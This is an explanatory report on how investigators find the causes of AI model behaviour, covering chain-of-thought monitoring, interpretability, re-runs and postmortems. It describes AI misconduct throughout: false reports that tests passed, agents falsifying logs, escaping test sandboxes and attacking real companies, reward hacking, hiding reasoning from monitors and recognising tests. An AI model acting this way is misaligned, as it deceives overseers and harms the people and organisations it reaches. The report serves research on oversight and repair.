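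Even a system that never changes is practically impossible to test adequately for very rare failures. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist whom Jones quotes, discussed a commercial aviation target of a one-in-a-billion probability of an accident per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that an aircraft met this target would take three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years. Strigini says that flying an aircraft before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence engineers have from other evidence, such as what they know about its design. But he and Littlewood judged that this other evidence was also too weak to support such extreme claims. An explanation of how a system works may justify more confidence than testing alone, but that confidence still has limits.

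A long safe record is of little use for deciding what to repair after an accident. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, after an automatic system responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the plane's nose down. The system relied heavily on that one sensor, so every aircraft with the same system had the same design weakness. A regulator could not have learned this from earlier safe flights.

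### Models simple enough to read

Regulators would not have to choose between performance and explanation if developers used models that a person could read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use such models, and that trying to explain complex models after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe how the model reached its decision.

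*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly argues that complex models are acceptable for recognising handwriting or choosing advertisements, where mistakes do little harm, but that developers should always try to build an equally accurate readable model for high-stakes decisions. It is unclear whether these decisions ever require a complex model. Most developers never try to build a readable one, so they do not know whether it would be less accurate.

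Babic and colleagues partly agree. They think readable models may do as well when the data are a few meaningful measurements, such as those in a short medical record. For images and genetic sequences they expect a real loss of accuracy, and for detecting irregular heartbeats they would choose the more accurate model. But if a hospital used AI to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines among patients, they would want a readable model even if it were less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

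Hatherley and colleagues answer the "lethal prejudice" charge by arguing that a less accurate but readable system may help patients more, because an accurate prediction is useless if the doctor ignores or misunderstands it. This is plausible, but testing it requires comparing the two systems in a trial with real doctors, which is what people who favor judging systems by performance recommend. Rudin's proposal doesn't help with general-purpose chatbots, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same work.

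A readable model can also give false assurance. Someone who understood the pneumonia model perfectly but didn't know about intensive care might wrongly conclude that asthma protects people. Understanding a system also doesn't make it acceptable. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* recalls that students in England protested because they learned that a simple algorithm had set their grades using their schools' past results, a method that favoured rich schools.

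A regulator faces a similar danger if a developer's persuasive account of its system leads the regulator to accept weaker tests. One protection is to make the developer use the account to predict the results of tests that nobody has run yet. Someone else then runs the tests, and the regulator rejects the account if the predictions are wrong.

### Which decisions need a cause?

Good trials may be enough for a regulator when failures happen often enough to be counted, the system stays the same, and its users and conditions match those in the trial. Other decisions require the regulator to predict what will happen outside the trial's conditions, or to give people reasons.

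| Regulator's decision | Can good trials suffice? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a fixed version of a diagnostic tool for one defined use | Usually | Monitoring after approval |
| Compare ordinary crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers | Yes, for the places and conditions covered | Separate results for each city |
| Extend approval to new hospitals or a new use | Only with new trials | Otherwise, evidence of what the system relies on |
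| Approve an update without repeating the trials | No | Evidence that the change cannot affect the tested behaviour |
| Accept good conduct in a test that the model may have recognised | No | Experiments that show why it behaved well |
| Return a system to service after a serious accident | No | The cause, and a test of the repair |
| Allow a system to ration treatment or refuse loans | No | Reasons that affected people can check and challenge |
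| Accept that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely | No | Knowledge of the design, and limits on the damage a failure could do |

When a decision depends on knowing why a system fails or succeeds and nobody can explain it, the regulator can restrict the system to the uses and version that the trials covered, or refuse approval. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the regulator would also have to limit what the system can reach, for example by keeping it off the open internet, because the trials are too few to rule out a rare disaster even in tested uses.

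## Which records and methods explain behaviour, and how reliable are they?

Investigators look for the causes of a model's behaviour in six main sources: activity logs, re-runs with one condition changed, the model's chain of thought, after-the-fact explanation methods, the model's internal activity, and its training data. None of these is reliable enough to use alone, but they fail in different ways, so investigators can often use one to check another.

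Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and then run the project's tests, which check whether the program still works. The agent replies that it has fixed the bug and that all the tests pass, but it never ran them. It may have skipped them because they take two hours, or it may have mistaken an earlier run for a new one. Or its training may have rewarded reports of success that nobody verified.

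### Activity logs

The software that carries out an agent's commands can record each one with its time and result. In the example, the log would show the agent opening two files, editing one and sending its report, with no command to start the suite. Investigators first need this record of what the system did, because without it they wouldn't know that the report was false.

A log can make an honest report look false if the agent ran the suite through an online service that the log doesn't cover. It can also seem to confirm a false report, for example when a command named "test" finished without an error because it found no checks to run. Investigators therefore have to read the command's output, which should show how many checks ran. Logging software may also attribute an action to the wrong party, as it did in the airline tests, where it recorded the grader's work as the agents'. Since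 an agent may falsify its own log, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, investigators also need a record that the agent can't access, such as one kept by the testing service.

Even a perfect log would not show why the agent skipped the suite.

### Re-running the agent with one change

To find out what prompted the false report, investigators can restart the agent from just before the report and run it many times, with and without one change. Suppose they suspect the two-hour wait. They run the agent 100 times with the slow suite and get 40 false reports, then 100 times with a suite that takes ten seconds and get 10.

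Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology, the excess fraction, to interpret results like these. If *p*₁ is the rate of the behaviour with the supposed cause and *p*₀ is the rate without it, then

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

The wait therefore influenced at least 75% of the agent's false reports with the slow suite. This assumes that other causes produce no more false reports with the slow suite than with the fast one. The true share could be higher, because the wait may also have influenced some reports that would have been false anyway.

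The programmer can't use the formula to determine whether the wait influenced the one report she received. Bürger and colleagues stress that experiments of this kind support claims about a set of responses, not about an individual one. Similarly, doctors know that smoking causes most lung cancers among smokers but can't prove that it caused a particular patient's. A developer who wants fewer false reports can act on the rate, but a court that has to decide what happened on one afternoon would want more evidence.

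A re-run can isolate a cause only if investigators change one thing at a time. If they replace a slow test suite with a fast one that also prints a simpler result, they can't tell whether the speed or the simpler result mattered. They also need the original model, which may be gone, as it was for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. And a re-run tests only causes that somebody has already thought of, so investigators need another source of hypotheses.

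### Chains of thought

The agent's chain of thought is the obvious place to look for a hypothesis about its behaviour. If the agent wrote that the test suite would take too long and that the fix was surely right, investigators would know within minutes what to change in a re-run.

Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two good reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. The design of today's language models forces them to write out their reasoning when a task is difficult, and models struggle to suppress information even when told to. Developers use AI monitors to read chains of thought and catch misconduct as it happens. Bürger and colleagues cite an experiment in which such monitors caught reward hacking on coding tasks with high reliability. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor,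 had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contributed to the paper. They considered monitoring promising but imperfect, and thought developers could easily lose it. Models might drift away from readable English, training might directly or indirectly push the chain of thought to look a certain way, or developers might build models that reason in numbers instead of words.

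#### Do models mention what influenced them?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If the chain of thought of the agent that skipped its test suite left out influences as often, investigators who relied on it would usually miss the cause.

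*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual reading of such experiments. Its own hints take the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. The paper argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It may accurately give some of the steps that led to the answer and omit others, which makes it incomplete but not false. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an investigator much if the missing step caused the failure. The paper also warns against simply searching the text for the hint, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

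Researchers can also test faithfulness by altering the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into Claude models' reasoning. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious inserted mistake, the answer probably did not depend on that part of the text. According to the paper, these and other experiments show that a model's faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. One experiment found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only one type of hint.

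One explanation for the omissions is that the questions were too easy. If a model can answer without a chain of thought, the text may justify an answer it has already computed. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitors can rely on a chain of thought when the model needs it to reach the answer.

Bürger and colleagues found that chains of thought can omit influences on a model's answer even when the model needs a chain of thought to answer correctly. They tested four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on problems that included difficult medical diagnoses. They counted a chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. They then compared the model's answers with and without particular facts about the patient, and applied the excess-fraction formula. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct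 answers, and one clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need the chain of thought for only part of a task. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single internal step. They suspect that chains of thought will reliably reveal a factor only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. By this reasoning, the coding agent might have written pages about the bug and nothing about the test suite because writing that the checks passed takes no working out. Forging a detailed and consistent record of a test run would be much harder to do without writing out the steps.

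#### What changed in 2026

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability here means how accurately a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

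Astra also has more control over what it writes. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. It has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Such tasks include falsely reporting that some checks have passed.

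A confession in a chain of thought is still just as useful. If the agent wrote that it was skipping the suite to save time, investigators should take that seriously and test it. But they can infer less than before from a chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

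### After-the-fact explanation methods

Asking an agent why it produced a finished output is the simplest way to explain that output, but the agent's answer is new text and may be no more reliable than Claude Opus 4.7's claim that it had permission to attack a company.

Other methods calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For example, investigators could blank out each sentence of the programmer's request in turn and measure how much less probable the agent's words "all the checks pass" become. If blanking out "Tell me when all the checks pass" caused the largest drop, that would suggest that the agent had echoed the request. To test this, investigators could re-run the agent with that sentence changed to "Tell me the result of the checks."

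Two such methods can disagree about a decision even if neither makes a mistake. Take a lender's system that refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant who has both. There are several reasonable ways to divide the responsibility for her refusal between the two facts:

| Calculation | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one fact and see whether the refusal disappears | 0 | 0 |
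| Start with an applicant who has neither problem, and add one | 1 | 1 |
| Add the two facts in both possible orders, and average the effect of each | ½ | ½ |

The first calculation gives zeros because the other fact would still lead to a refusal. The second gives ones because either fact is enough. The third underlies SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods. The results differ because each calculation measures something different, and the question "Which fact mattered more?" is too vague to have a single answer.

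The choice of comparison matters as much as the method. Suppose another lender's system deducts 20 points from an applicant's score because she lives in a poor district and 10 because her income is low. She scores 30 points less than a well-paid applicant from a prosperous district, and her district accounts for two thirds of that gap. But she scores only 10 points less than a well-paid neighbour, and her income accounts for the whole gap. By choosing the second comparison, a lender can leave the effect of her district out of its explanation while giving only correct numbers.

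*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, the provider can choose the method, settings and comparison that suit it, and the recipient usually has no correct explanation to check the result against. The argument is weaker for an engineer debugging her own system, because she has no reason to mislead herself. For a regulator, it suggests setting the method and comparison before anyone sees the results, then changing the supposedly important facts to see whether the decision changes.

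### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Investigators can study these to look for what the agent represented internally when it reported the checks as passed, including anything it left out of its chain of thought. Anyone who has the weights can record all the activations, but it is difficult to work out what they mean.

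*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to turn activations into text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The idea is that the second copy can reconstruct the activations accurately only if the description contains information about them.

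The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A tool that always predicted the average activations would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of their cases closely resembles that of the agent that never ran its test suite. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. This was the right answer but a false account of what the tool had returned. The activation descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer.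 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

They checked part of this account with attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates how much particular internal features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

For the coding agent, investigators would read the descriptions from the words of the report and from the steps before it. If the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a completed test run, the false report was probably a mistake. If descriptions from several steps before the report mentioned an invented result, the false report looks more like a plan. Investigators can't make this distinction from a log, and they can make it from a chain of thought only if the model happens to write about it.

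#### How much of the text is true?

The descriptions contain many false claims. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the text to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an outside test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both copies learn from descriptions that Claude writes, and the testers told Claude to make these false. The finished tool still reconstructed activations almost as well as a normally trained one (FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70), although 99.3% of its claims did not fit the text the model had been reading.

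Even the normally trained version's claims fit the text only 7.6% of the time. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 is much better, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports its rates as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people and other named things, and 24% for details. The outside test used an old model and little training data. Encouragingly, when the testers had Claude add a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every description, further training soon removed the sentence.

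Investigators can check claims about the text by reading it, but the claims they need are about the model's reasoning, and those are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, because these are more likely to be true. They also run experiments. In one, the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, then converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. This is good evidence that the description had identified a cause of the model's choice. A similar experiment, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked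 only about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which auditors had to find a hidden motivation trained into a model. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but auditors with the tool still failed in most attempts.

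The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Investigators can't run it on all of a long transcript, so they need the log to decide which parts to examine.

#### Detectors and deliberate changes

A probe, which needs fewer resources, is a small detector that researchers train to recognise one concept in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking and probes that detect it. A probe could monitor every step of the coding agent's work and flag the false report as it happens. But Henry, who builds probes, says that his detect whether a concept is present, not what the model intends. An agent that represents the idea of a false claim may be about to make one or may be trying to avoid it. Henry also cites research in which attackers made a probe miss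 every case, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

Researchers can also change activations to find out what a good result depended on. Henry recounts a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but said in more than 80 of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. The model mentioned the suspicion less often, and some of the changes made it misbehave in as many as 8 or 9% of scenarios. Random changes had neither effect. The perfect score had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, though even with these changes it did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

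Results from the text-writing tool suggest that models often recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The evidence for these figures is indirect, because nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test. As one would expect, the figures fall when researchers make a test more realistic and rise when they make it less so.

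#### What interpretability researchers expect

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. This had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce useful results within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Tools that turn activations into text have become useful enough for Anthropic to base monitors on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

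Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts within single neurons, which would make the neurons almost impossible to read directly, but Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Henry points out that the audits behind this claim are preliminary and that the example from the largest model covers a hand-picked part of it. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what individual neurons respond to would not be enough to explain even a single false report, which depends on how a great many neurons act together.

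Interpretability played no reported part in explaining the attack on Hugging Face. Henry searched the 91 pages that METR published and found no mention of "activation" or "interpretability".

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Investigators who know that the agent skips slow test suites still have to explain why it learned to. They would search its training for episodes in which it reported running checks it had not run, and see how those episodes scored. If a scorer had read only the agent's final message, false reports of success would have scored as high as true ones and taken less effort.

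Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a successful search for the reason early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Activation descriptions from five such conversations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the text contained any plausible clue. In one case, the clue seemed to be the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

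This suggested that someone might have translated foreign questions in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach the model to guess the user's "real" language from tiny hints. The researchers searched for such pairs and found them. This is much better evidence than a match noticed while browsing, because the researchers had predicted what they would find.

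A match can easily be a coincidence, because training data are so extensive that a search will turn up examples of almost any behaviour, including many that had no effect. The strongest test is to train a copy of the model without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this is expensive for a large model, and outsiders can't do it. The search may also find nothing. Anthropic notes that the responsible examples might be extremely rare, or that no particular examples may be responsible. It looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but did not find a definitive root cause.

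### Should AI reasoning stay readable?

Chains of thought are the only evidence of a model's reasoning that an investigator can read without special tools, and developers can decide how much of this evidence exists. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make models more capable by making them harder to scrutinise. It cites a series of incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. In others, Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model escaped from a testing environment and hacked several companies.

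Suppose the programmer trusts the coding agent's false report that it ran the checks, and releases a program that fails and costs her customers money. If the agent's reasoning is readable, she may be able to use it to show that the false report was not an honest mistake. Otherwise, the developer can say it was, and she cannot disprove that. A law could make the developer compensate her regardless of the agent's reasoning, so she would not need to read it, but the compensation would not reveal what to repair.

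The main argument for less readable designs is that they may work better. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. This lets it do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. Forkast describes this as trading legible reasoning for greater capability. A defender of such designs could also argue that readable reasoning was never fully reliable, as the experiments with hints showed, and that a model's behaviour matters most. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

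That last point is an advantage, but it does not replace readable reasoning. Evaluators can count violations that show up in a model's actions. They have much more trouble detecting behaviour that is harmful only because of the reason for it. For example, when a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. If the model's reasoning is also hidden, evaluators have to rely on interpretability tools that Anthropic does not yet trust as a first line of defence.

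*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says that preserving this ability remains a core goal of its research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish standard measurements of how well monitors can read their models, and treat such monitoring as one layer of protection among several. Published measurements would at least let outsiders see how much each new design reduces readability.

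### Combining the sources

To investigate the false report, it makes sense to first confirm from independent logs that the test suite never ran, then form hypotheses from the agent's chain of thought and activations, and test them by re-running the agent. Searching the training data should come last, because it is far easier once investigators know what they are looking for.

| Source | Question it answers | Main weakness | Cross-check |
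|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What did the system do? | Gaps, wrong attributions and falsified entries | A second record that the agent can't alter |
| Re-runs with one change | What in the situation prompted it? | They give rates, not the cause of a single output, and test only causes that someone suspects | Predict the result of a new change, then try it |
| Chain of thought | What steps and reasons did the model write down? | It can leave out or misstate what influenced the model | Compare it with the log, then change the stated reason and re-run |
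| After-the-fact methods | Which parts of the input mattered? | The result depends on the method and the comparison | Fix both in advance, then change the input and re-run |
| Interpretability | What inside the model produced it? | Tools make false claims, and investigators need the model's weights | Change the activations, or use a second tool |
| Training data | What in training caused it? | Matching examples may have had no effect | Train a copy without them |

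## What can developers improve once they know the cause?

A developer who knows why a model misbehaves can try to remove the cause, but still has to find out whether the behaviour has stopped. The work has five steps:

1. Propose a cause, and state when the fault should and shouldn't occur if the proposal is right.
2. Reproduce the fault often enough to measure its rate.
3. Change the supposed cause, leave everything else alone, and measure the rate again.
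4. Test the repaired system on new cases, including tasks it used to do well.
5. Watch for the fault after release.

Suppose a two-hour wait seems to explain why the coding agent falsely reported that its tests had passed. Its developers let it do other work while the tests run, and false reports fall from 40 in 100 runs to 10. But the agent still falsely claims to have finished other slow jobs, such as long downloads, because the repair left a more general cause in place. If training had rewarded reports that nobody verified, the developers would have to correct the scorer and train the model again. If the agent had mistaken an old test result for a new one, printing the time beside each result might be enough, and retraining would waste money.

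The fourth step also guards against repairs that cause problems elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in an experiment where Claude devised methods to correct alignment failures. The company rejected a method only if it harmed a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, so the accepted methods may have harmed other abilities. It also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

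### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company released the update anyway. The model did well on standard sets of test questions, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

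The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. The update had added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's trials use the same kind of rating to compare models, so if users tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

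OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this without knowing the cause. Restoring an earlier version is often the fastest repair, which is a good reason not to insist on an explanation before acting. But it also removes the good parts of the update, which here included candidate improvements to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. OpenAI would have to know which changes had caused the flattery to bring the good parts back safely.

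OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and its account does not mention retraining the model with one change left out. The third step is therefore missing, and the thumbs-up signal remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause. The company's main reforms address why it missed the fault. It said it would test for sycophancy before release, and would block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the metrics looked good. These reforms are useful whichever training change was responsible.

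### One complaint with six causes

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to as much as 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. On 25 August, a misconfiguration started making very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions.

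The third fault went back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next token and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and whether it did could depend on irrelevant details such as whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually replaced it with an exact calculation.

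Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the company depended on users for examples. Afterwards it developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

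In March 2026 the same complaint arose about Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three new causes.

| Cause | What users noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers (2025) | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same people | Correct the routing |
| Servers were misconfigured (2025) | Foreign characters and obvious errors in code | Undo the change, and test for stray characters |
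| A shortcut for choosing tokens failed (2025) | The same prompt worked once and failed the next time | Use an exact calculation |
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning (2026) | Claude seemed less intelligent | Restore the higher default |
| A bug deleted earlier reasoning at every turn (2026) | Claude was forgetful and repetitive | Correct the code |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies (2026) | Worse code | Remove the instruction |

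Retraining Claude would have been the wrong repair in all six cases. Anthropic found the effect of the length limit by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the result each time. The limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but scores fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. The deletion bug was in code meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. It took more than a week to find, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, including when staff tested the public version.

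The repairs to the 2025 faults seem to have held, since nothing in the 2026 account suggests that those faults came back. Anthropic had also promised better detection, but its tests and its staff's own use of the product again failed to reproduce the problem at first. Many users noticed it sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and introduce risky changes gradually.

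### What Anthropic changed after the break-ins

Claude models' attacks on real organisations during security tests led to much larger changes. On 31 August 2026 Anthropic attributed the attacks to a failure of operational security and to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task).

The security failure was that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has now added a monitor that checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt several practices:

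- Before each evaluation, they should verify that the environment is sealed, and before a series of runs they should have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision.
- They should confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task often looks for a solution outside the permitted limits.
- Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

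The third practice follows from the investigation. The false claim that there was no internet access may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. An instruction not to use the internet still makes sense even if someone has left the connection open.

Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the models' conduct, especially tasks that a model could pass by cheating, or only by cheating. It had been trying to remove such tasks for months. In February it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as flawed. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, and flawed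 tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. This was the model that attacked a simulated Hugging Face. In other simulations, it tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. It had not behaved as badly before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause serious misconduct, but it does not show how much such rewards contributed to the real attacks. Anthropic does not think they were the only cause.

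### Did the changes work?

Anthropic replayed the three main incidents to its monitors, and the new blocking monitors reliably caught them. This was an easy test, because Anthropic had built these monitors in response to the incidents. A harder test used the monitor in Claude Code's "auto mode", which was designed to block dangerous actions during ordinary programming work. That monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

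The evidence about how the models behaved comes from two simulations. In one, the only way to complete a security exercise was to go outside its limits. In the other, models could complete programming tasks only by probing or breaking out of a closed environment. The table lists models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Runs with severe harm in the security exercise | Runs in which it tried to break out |
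|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Mythos 5 did unusually badly, so comparing the newest models with it alone exaggerates the progress. The figures for breaking out are more encouraging, because the newest models did better than all the older ones.

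These results are also hard to credit to the diagnosis. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, yet the newer models already showed less of it. The company thinks the improvement came from better training tasks introduced for other reasons. Developers can evidently reduce a fault without explaining it, or even while barely measuring it.

Changing a model's training can also make its alignment worse. Anthropic left the early exercises in respecting limits out of Mythos 5's training, and the model scored slightly worse on alignment tests than a version trained with them, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the version without them much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, but Anthropic no longer thinks they were a major cause.

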